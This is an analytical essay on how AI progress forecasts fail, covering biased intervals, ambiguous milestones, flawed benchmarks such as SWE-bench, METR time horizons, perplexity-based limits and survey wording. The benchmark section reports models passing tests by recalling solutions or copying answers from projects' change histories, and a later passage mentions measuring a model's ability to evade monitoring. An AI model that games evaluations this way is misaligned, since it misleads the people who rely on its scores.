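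Carbon capture may also be more like a construction project than a benchmark. When the world total is only 10,000 tonnes a year, a forecast of 320,000 can depend on a few large plants opening on time. Forecasts for big projects can err very reliably in one direction. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that no cost forecast for an Olympic Games had ever turned out too high, and that the Summer Games had overrun by 252% on average, so an Olympic planner can safely add something to the budget.

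The record of AI forecasts shows no such regularity. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviews questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting site. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress. Within about two years, language models had improved faster than most experts expected.

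Forecasts also err in different directions for different capabilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares survey forecasts of AI milestones with the years they happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and answer open-ended factual questions in 2022, four years earlier. But when the article was written, AI could not yet beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which the survey had expected in 2020, or fold laundry as well as the best humans, expected in 2021. Moving the laundry forecast earlier to match the results on language tasks would have made it less accurate.

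### Correcting for width

A forecaster who doesn't know which way the next error will go can still widen the interval, by an amount that depends on how often past intervals contained the actual value. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, an 80% interval should extend 1.28 standard deviations to each side. An interval that contains the actual value only 58% of the time, as the revenue intervals did, extends 0.81, so it should have been about 1.6 times as wide. By the same calculation, the software professionals whose 90% intervals contained the actual time in 64% of their first tasks needed intervals 1.8 times as wide.

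These two corrections differ a good deal in practice, for example when applied to a forecast that AI will reach some capability in 24 months, with an 80% interval of 12 to 48 months.

| Correction | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 to 48 months |
| Add 30% | 31 months | 16 to 62 months |
| Widen 1.6 times on a logarithmic scale | 24 months | 8 to 73 months |

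If the capability arrives after ten months, only the widened interval contains it. If it arrives after 70, the same is true.

Widening the intervals is a crude remedy. The revenue forecasts missed mostly because the median was too low, and a wider interval treats that bias as random error. Most of the benchmark questions in the 2025 survey did not need wider intervals, because the existing ones were already about right. A forecaster with good evidence of bias on a particular measure should move the median instead of widening the interval.

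A company's own launch date is the clearest case for moving the centre of a forecast, because the software record correctly points to a later date, though not to the right amount of delay. Adding 30% to the promised wait for Grok 5 would have moved Musk's first date only from December 2025 to February 2026. The company's own past promises are a better guide to how much to add, and where those are few, Todd's range of one to three times the promised wait is a reasonable start.

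## Whether a capability can be defined precisely enough to date

Moving a forecast's date or widening its range corrects for misjudging how fast AI will progress, but it doesn't help if the forecaster and the reader have different capabilities in mind. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording of the question moved the forecast date by more than half a century.

### Every task or every occupation

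In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two very similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it.

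The combined forecast gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years. But if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should not come later.

By comparison, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected that milestone 11 years earlier than the others did. Individual respondents differed by more than 69 years, but some may also have read the question differently.

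The survey team doesn't know what causes the gap but suggests several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have counted physical work only when they thought about occupations, or estimated dates for adoption despite the instructions.

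The jobs respondents named count somewhat against the physical-work explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. If respondents had been thinking mainly about physical work, builders and electricians should have ranked higher. The assumption about disruption also seems too small a difference to explain 69 years, unless many respondents expected science to stop for decades.

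### Broad terms and narrow thresholds

Broad milestones such as AGI or full automation are close to what governments and companies need to know. They are also hard to date, even in hindsight, because people can disagree for years about whether they have arrived. A benchmark threshold avoids this disagreement, since anyone can check whether a score has passed 85%. But a benchmark can stop measuring the capability that made the threshold worth forecasting.

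SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug fixing behind one of *AI 2027*'s missed predictions, lost its value in this way. OpenAI created it in 2024 by asking engineers to review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that looked sound. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Others checked for features the problem hadn't asked for.

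That comes to about 82 flawed problems, which leaves 418 of the 500, or 83.6%, without a known flaw. *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% therefore required a model to pass at least seven flawed problems, and the 2025 survey's median forecast of 88% required at least 22. A model could pass some of them by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes, which described the change the test required. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, so scores near the top of the scale increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the problems before.

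OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% of them broken, including 9.4% whose main fault was a test too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which made scores too high. A model that passed every sound task and every weakly tested one would score only about 75%, so the rest of the 80.3% must have come from guessing unstated requirements, remembering solutions or looking them up. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' own change histories.

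A benchmark can also keep its name while the way it is run changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" and records a February 2026 major upgrade to the software that lets a model work on the problems. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the test's 500 problems. A forecast of "85% on SWE-bench Verified" doesn't specify which version counts.

METR has kept its time-horizon measure usable by revising the tasks. Version 1.1, released at the end of January 2026, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

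In its note on that correction, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% or so that METR had made public. The model had therefore passed eight hours only if those tasks counted. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, which supplies only five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation RE-Bench requires.

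METR also altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Removing the real model's occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length and 80% at a longer one. The real model would therefore have met a forecast of a 50% horizon of at least ten hours that the better model would have missed.

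### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. This test is much more specific than a broad term like AGI, but it is harder to check than a benchmark threshold because no company is likely to face that choice. An outsider could only infer when the test was met.

The group first dated this milestone by choosing a time horizon to represent it, but its members could not agree on one. A model might finish very long self-contained tasks like METR's and still be unable to replace engineers, who also have to interpret vague requests and remember why they built a system as they did. If the right horizon is between one and ten working years, the range covers 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. If no finite horizon is enough, the method gives no date.

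In August 2026 the group added methods based on coding uplift and on revenue, and gave uplift the most weight. The simple uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so with current uplift u₀, required uplift u₁ and doubling time d, the wait is

d × log₂((u₁ − 1)/(u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's figures of 2, 20 and five months give May 2028. The table changes one of these figures at a time, with time counted from August 2026.

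| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 10 | 3.2 | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Required uplift of 100 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |

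Changing the threshold moves the dates less than one might expect. The figure of 32 comes from the group's full model, and the group considers it somewhat too high, but using it instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. Even requiring an uplift of 100 adds only a year. The main advantage of uplift over time horizons is that people who disagree about the definition can still give similar dates.

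But the uplift method moves much of the uncertainty from the milestone to current uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR (2026) says an accurate experiment is very difficult to run, and cites self-reported productivity gains of around 4 times from Anthropic and around 2 times from its own research, both published with strong cautions. Raising the starting figure from 2 to 4 brings the date forward by eight months, more than twice the effect of choosing between 20 and 32. The growth rate is just as uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

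For the revenue method, the group relates the leading company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. At that rate, a guess that is wrong by a factor of two changes the date by less than four months. Companies publish revenue or leak it, so this is the easiest of the three measures to check. It is also the furthest from the definition of an automated coder, since a company can earn more by giving customers a larger share of its computing power or raising its margins, without its models getting better at coding.

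### An audit of the data

A forecaster who has chosen a milestone still needs past data that connect it to something predictable. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build such a forecast from public records but audited the records instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights, and uses evidence published up to 12 August 2026. For each system, Costa recorded which measurements existed, who made them and which version of a test they used.

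Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon. Training compute was missing for 19 of the closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. Anyone predicting horizons from compute must therefore rely on seven systems or guess the missing values. The values are missing mainly because companies chose not to disclose them.

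METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa calculates that the evidence is only as diverse as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. A mistake in METR's method could therefore affect most of these results at once, as the March correction showed on a small scale.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its tasks. One doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of seven months on the old scale would then be 5.8 months on the new one, even if the AI systems were the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, treated faster estimated progress as its most important news. The change of tasks may explain some of that acceleration, though seven systems are too few to say how much.

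Costa selected the systems in the audit, so the percentages describe only that sample, and companies may have much better private data. The audit's comparison between versions also treats the old scores as exact. METR's update log shows that in 2025 it added results for several models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The audit includes no such results, possibly because Costa used version 1.1. A forecaster could fill some of the gaps with the older measurements, but would then have to convert between the two scales.

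### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring AI progress by perplexity, which seems to avoid the problem of worn-out tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

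Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's average loss per token, so a loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. A model with that perplexity is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity doesn't rely on a set of problems that models can finish solving, and Lorica notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

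A week earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had said he expected new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he didn't know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Loss would fall through that 0.02-wide range in about six or seven weeks at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, but it would take 11 months at the earlier pace.

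Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second would look much closer to a limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this.

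Anthropic's Jared Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

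Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that companies restricted in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic says that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents, which supports this concern.

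The second and third objections apply only when loss is used as a limit. Forecasting loss gives nobody a reason to distort it. The first objection also applies to forecasts, since a perfect forecast of loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan suggests they might be a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last again raises the problem of measuring uplift.

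### Several tests, a panel or a rulebook

Using several indicators protects a forecast from the failure of any one, but only if the question states how to combine them. Suppose a milestone relies on three tests, each with an independent 20% chance of a false alarm. If any one test is enough to declare the milestone reached, the chance of a false alarm rises to 49%. If two must agree, it falls to 10%. Real tests are less independent. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both took their problems from the histories of existing software projects, and they failed for similar reasons. Sound indicators can also disagree, as when Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures.

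A panel can judge a broad milestone, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about when most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. The panel can still make that judgment if a test becomes unusable, and the result depends less on one person's opinion than in the 2022 tournament's question about what Nick Bostrom would affirm. But the panellists are forecasting their own votes, and someone who predicted 2050 may be slow to agree in 2035 that AGI exists.

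Expert judges can disagree even on narrow questions. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, while engineers who separately reviewed the same set marked 249. A panel judging whether AI outperforms the best professionals in hundreds of occupations would face a far harder question, so it would need shared evidence and a fixed schedule of votes.

The third remedy is to publish rules for what happens when a test changes. Costa recommends that a forecast state the version of the test, the software and computing budget given to the model, and how scores on one version convert to another. For example, LEAP's panellists answered a question about an eight-hour time horizon in spring 2026, when METR was using version 1.1. By November METR had added much longer tasks, so a forecaster could be right on one set of tasks and wrong on the other.

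METR helps by publishing results from both versions and a dated list of changes, but converting reliably between versions would take more work. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale would require about 31 systems measured on both versions, but only seven have been measured on both so far. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so evaluating 24 more one after another would take about six months to a year.

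A rule that takes less work is to name the test and version, and to have a panel decide the question if the publisher withdraws the test or declares it unreliable before the deadline. For a question about bug fixing, the panel might examine a fresh sample of problems that no model could have seen in training. The forecaster would know in advance that scoring above 85% on a flawed test would not count.

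## Which question formats produce better forecasts

Two forecasters who agree on the test, the version and the rules can still give very different answers if the question is worded differently for each. Researchers can show that wording changes answers by putting two versions of a question to similar groups, but they also need the outcomes to show that one version gives better forecasts. Software researchers have outcomes for several formats, mostly from tasks that take hours or days. For most of the wordings in AI surveys, researchers know only that the answers differ.

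### Asking for a range or for a probability

Questions about uncertainty usually fix the probability and ask for a range, such as a 90% interval. In *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, Jørgensen and Teigen (2002) instead fixed the range, for example from half to double the developer's own best estimate, and asked how likely the actual effort was to fall inside it. This made the forecasts significantly more accurate.

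They suggest three reasons for the improvement. A developer can answer the new question by recalling how often past jobs took more than twice the estimate. The developer also can't look more competent by giving a narrower range, because the range is already set. Finally, anchoring has less influence.

The new format fails when the range is narrow. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe developers who thought it at least 60% likely that the actual time would be within 10% of their estimate, but only 15% of the projects were that close.

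The spread of errors in company task records may explain both results. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling, 68% of tasks take between half and double the estimate, but only 12% are within 10% of it. A developer who answers "about 65%" to every question would look well calibrated on the wide range and very overconfident on the narrow one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing a range for which the answer people naturally give is about right.

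Someone asking about AI can check whether forecasters account for a range's width by asking for the probabilities of a wide range and a narrow one. With the standard deviation of 1.5 doublings used earlier for time horizons, the outcome has about a 50% chance of falling between half and double the central forecast, and about an 8% chance of falling within 10% of it. A forecaster who gives both ranges similar probabilities is ignoring the difference.

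Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also show how to turn a record of past errors into a probability distribution. Suppose a developer estimates that a task will take 10 hours. Two of ten similar past tasks took 90% of the estimate or less, and eight of ten took 150% or less. The new task then has a 20% chance of taking 9 hours or less and an 80% chance of taking 15 hours or less. A lognormal curve through those two points has a median of 11.6 hours and a 90% interval from 7 to 19 hours, so the developer doesn't have to judge which range they are 90% sure of.

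The method would work for a company's product launches if someone had recorded enough of its promises. Suppose two in ten of a company's products arrived within the promised wait and eight in ten within two and a half times that wait. A new promise of six months would then have a median of nine and a half months and a 90% interval of about 4 to 23 months. The method would work less well for a new kind of milestone, because it assumes the new forecast is about as difficult as the old ones.

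### Feedback and combining forecasts

Feedback improves accuracy slowly. The professionals who learned after each of 30 tasks how long it had actually taken were still overconfident after 20 rounds, although they had no stake in the results. AI forecasters seldom see 30 outcomes of the same kind.

People with no stake in the outcome also need less feedback. In one experiment, outsiders judged a developer's uncertainty better than developers judged their own, after seeing estimates and actual times for only three tasks. This suggests asking outsiders who know a company's record how likely it is to meet its next target, though the experiment did not test forecasts of research.

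Combining several people's forecasts has also improved accuracy. It did so in the 2022 tournament, and the software professionals' intervals captured the outcome more often when they worked in teams. The more cautious members seemed to have the most influence in those teams. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that this may not happen elsewhere, since discussion can also make a group more willing to take risks. An organiser can avoid this by collecting the forecasts separately and taking the median.

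Combining forecasts removes only the errors that people don't share. If n forecasters each have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If individual forecast errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 doublings and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the error of the average forecast has a standard deviation of 1.19 doublings with four forecasters and 1.08 with 25. Adding more forecasters can't bring it below 1.06. AI forecasters read the same news and extend the same charts, so their errors are probably well correlated, and even a large panel can miss badly in one direction.

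The method of combining probabilities also matters, especially when some forecasters give very low ones. Adamczewski compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean of odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%.

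The geometric method suits a panel whose extreme answers can be taken at face value. It failed on the 2023 survey of AI researchers because many of their fitted curves were almost at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such answer determines the combined result. Adamczewski could avoid this only by replacing the extreme answers with less extreme ones, and the result depends heavily on which replacement values he judged reasonable.

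### How much work, or how much time

Most time forecasts estimate how long a fixed amount of work will take. A manager can also ask how much work will be finished in a fixed time, which is the everyday version of a level question. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) compared the two forms in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, using reading tasks, software projects and a familiar walk.

The answers implied a slower pace when more time was available. Students expected to read four pages in five minutes but only ten in 30, a drop from 0.8 pages a minute to 0.33. IT professionals expected a developer to finish 20% of a project in 20 hours but only 50% in 100 hours, half the pace. In both cases, five or six times as much time raised expected output only two and a half times, so output grew roughly with the square root of the time available when it should have grown about in proportion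 to it.

The likely reason is that people judge small amounts as larger than they are and large amounts as smaller. In one experiment, people watched a circle appear and then held down a key for what felt like the same length of time. When the circle appeared for between 494 and 847 milliseconds, they underestimated the longest interval. A week later, the intervals ranged from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and the same people overestimated the 847-millisecond interval. Both times, their judgements moved towards the middle of the range they were seeing.

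The same tendency biases answers to the two forms of question in opposite directions. Five minutes feels longer than it is, so a student expects to read too much in that time. Two pages also feel like more than they are, so a student asked how long they will take to read allows too much time. This explains the paper's title, in which two pages need five minutes but five minutes are enough for four.

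Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, reports that the 94 professionals in the software study read about a real, finished project divided into ten pieces and forecast how a hypothetical developer would do on it. This kept their own ambition out of the answers. They generally expected more than the real project had achieved, so the forecasts for the 20-hour window were the most overoptimistic. When the question fixed the amount of work instead, they expected about the same efficiency for two pieces as for five.

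In an earlier experiment, by Hayes-Roth at RAND in 1980, people made the largest errors when they had little time and many things to do. People with two hours and 12 possible errands planned errands that would have taken about five hours. For a manager with no other information, the evidence therefore favours asking how long a given piece of work will take.

Software teams that plan week by week seem to be an exception. They fix the time and forecast the work, and their forecasts are fairly accurate because they start from how much they finished in recent weeks. A team that completed 10, 12 and 11 items in the last three weeks doesn't have to judge how much fits into a week. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that the bias is mainly a problem when people lack such data or ignore it.

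Questions about what level AI will reach usually come with past data. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 24 hours started from the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but it soon looked much too low. Such data can keep a forecaster from misjudging how much progress fits into a year, but they can't show that progress will be faster next year than last year.

### Units, length and order

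Units also affect forecasts. In one experiment, 74 software professionals estimated how much work two jobs would take. Half answered in work hours and half in workdays. The workday group also said how many hours they counted as a workday, so the researchers could convert their answers to hours.

| Job | Estimate given in hours | Estimate given in workdays, converted |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 45 hours | 88 hours |
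| Larger | 224 hours | 335 hours |

Forty hours sounds like more time than five days, so people who estimate in hours feel they will need less time. People also infer the size of a job from the unit, since a question about months suggests a large one. In one study, trial judges sentencing hypothetical cases gave an average of 9.7 years when they answered in years, but only 5.5 years when they answered in months. The unit seems to matter little when a question fixes the time and asks how much will get done. Students expected to read about nine pages whether they had "half an hour" or "30 minutes".

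The results suggest that a survey asking how many years remain until a milestone might get later dates than one asking how many months. This extrapolates from experiments on jobs and sentences, not new technology. Larger units may improve software estimates only because they raise estimates that tend to be too low. But they would have made many recent forecasts of AI benchmarks worse, since those already put progress too late.

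Careful resolution criteria make a question longer, and length can also change the answer. One group of software developers gave a median estimate of 66 hours for an application described in one paragraph. Another group read the same paragraph followed by a long, irrelevant account of the client's dating business, and gave a median estimate of 90 hours. But in a field experiment with real companies, the length of the specification made almost no difference to their estimates. People with experience of a task may be less easily misled, so the effect of length is a weak reason to leave criteria out.

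Question order can have a larger effect. Software professionals gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium job if they had just estimated a large one, and 95 hours if they had just estimated a small one. This makes it more plausible that AI researchers gave later dates for full automation because they had just estimated when surgeons and other occupations would be automated.

Very small probabilities are the most sensitive to format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they used the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. Neither answer can be scored before 2100, so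 the experiment shows only that at least one format is a very poor way to find out what people believe.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, half of the respondents answered the date question, giving a year for each stated probability. The other half answered the probability question, giving a probability for each stated year. The survey team calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years wordings.

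In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the fixed-years wording put a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people 34 years away. The fixed-probabilities wording put it 17 years away. The surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced later dates with fixed years. The raw answers, which Adamczewski published, show the gap before any curve-fitting:

| Median answer for machines doing every task | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
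|---|---|---|
| When the chance is 10% | 5 years away | 10 years away |
| When the chance is 50% | 20 years away | 40 years away |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |

Fixing the years in the question doubled the forecast wait at both probabilities. The effect was smaller for the automation of all occupations, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance after 40 years in one wording and 50 years in the other.

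When the question fixed the years, the median answer for retail salespeople was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. When it fixed the probabilities, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or later. A reader who saw results from only one wording could easily mistake the effect of that wording for the opinion of the respondents' profession.

The survey team doesn't know which wording is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but it makes the published date of 2047 partly a product of the survey's design. Wording doesn't fully explain the change in researchers' expectations since 2022, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

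Each person's wording was assigned at random, so researchers could help settle the question by scoring the two groups separately on tasks that AI has since learned to do. But the first tasks AI learns are bound to favour the wording that gives earlier dates, because tasks that will arrive late haven't arrived yet. For a fair test, researchers would choose the tasks and a year in advance, wait until that year and score every forecast for it, including those for tasks that AI still can't do.

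Each respondent also saw only one wording throughout the survey, to avoid confusion, so the results show that the groups disagreed but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

### LEAP's paired questions

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panellists both a level question and a date question about the 80% time horizon. The table starts from a record of 1.5 hours on 20 April, extrapolates the growth each group expected in 2026, and compares the result with the date the group gave for reaching eight hours.

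| Group | Level at end of 2026 | Doubling time in 2026 | Eight hours at that pace | Median date given | Doubling time needed after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | September 2027 | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | September 2027 | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | December 2027 | 2037 | 85–93 months |

The three groups gave nearly the same forecasts for the end of 2026 but were nine years apart on the date. For both of the experts' medians to be right, growth would have to slow to a quarter of its rate or less as soon as 2026 ended.

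Some forecasters may have expected a slowdown for good reasons, such as slower growth in computing power. Task difficulty is a weaker reason, because Fithian found that among METR tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A doubling between 3.4 and eight hours should therefore be about as hard as the doubling from 1.5 to three hours.

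A forecaster could also reach a late median without expecting gradual slowing. Suppose someone expects eight hours in September 2027 if growth continues, with a factor-of-two spread in the wait, but gives a 40% chance that progress stalls for decades first. Their median date is early 2029, and raising the chance of a stall to 45% moves it to the start of 2030.

The medians may also make the expected slowdown look larger than it was, because different people can supply the median on different questions. Imagine a panel of three:

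| Panellist | End of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 2031 | Very fast, then almost none |
| B | 3.4 hours | 2027 | Steady and fast |
| C | 2 hours | 2030 | Steady and slow |

The median level is 3.4 hours and the median date is 2030, just as for LEAP's experts, yet only one of the three expects a slowdown. But this effect can't explain the whole gap. If everyone had started from 1.5 hours and expected steady growth, the panellist with the middle growth rate would have given both medians, so the two would have matched. At least some panellists must therefore have expected growth to slow, unless some contradicted themselves.

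Some panellists probably did contradict themselves. The pattern resembles the students' reading forecasts, in which people expected a fast pace over a short window and a much slower one over a long window. If that explains LEAP's answers, the panellists judged eight months and several years on different mental scales and had no theory of why growth would slow after 2026. The individual answers would show this, since a panellist who really expected a slowdown could say why.

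Events have undermined these forecasts much more than the inconsistency did. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, the increase to that level was nearly nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the survey open until 11 May, so a few panellists may have known about the result.

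METR's November update shows even faster growth. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from 8 May, it passed eight hours in early October 2026 and will be about 14 hours at the end of the year.

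How much a 40-hour working week implies about the LEAP question depends on the success rate. If 40 hours is GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be 10 hours at the four-to-one ratio that older models suggested, but less than four hours at Claude Opus 4.5's ratio. Naam's converted figure of 26.7 hours suggests a clear pass. On balance, the experts' date of 2030 was probably more than three years too late, and their level for the end of 2026 was also too low.

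Asking both questions therefore showed that the forecasts were inconsistent, but not in which direction they were wrong. The level question was more useful in practice because the panel could see the error in its answers within weeks.

LEAP has also repeated one question in the same words, so changes in the answers can't be due to changes in wording. It asks how important AI will be in 2040 on a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts' ratings rose by an average of 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. Shifts of that size could easily have appeared if different people had answered a reworded question.

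### When a share of votes becomes a probability

LEAP's survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that date. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, mistakenly presented these predicted shares of the panel as the chance of each scenario.

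A share of votes isn't a probability. The forum post that criticised LEAP compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate's chance of winning. The two are related, but only through the forecaster's opinion of the panel. Suppose that p is the chance of rapid progress, that a is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that b is the share who would choose it if progress were not. The expected share of votes is

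v = p × a + (1 − p) × b, so p = (v − b) / (a − b).

An answer of 23% can then reflect very different beliefs:

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose it if progress is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Only the first row, in which the panel always agrees and is always right, matches the original report. The calculation also assumes that panellists gave the expected share. Someone who gave the most likely share instead might have answered 10% while believing that rapid progress had a 25% chance. Others may have misread the question and given their own probability, and nobody can now tell which number each person meant.

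One of LEAP's authors defended the design on the grounds that forecasts of the panel's future vote can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now give the 23% as a share of panellists.

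The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the mistake by asking for the probability of a majority vote rather than a share of votes.

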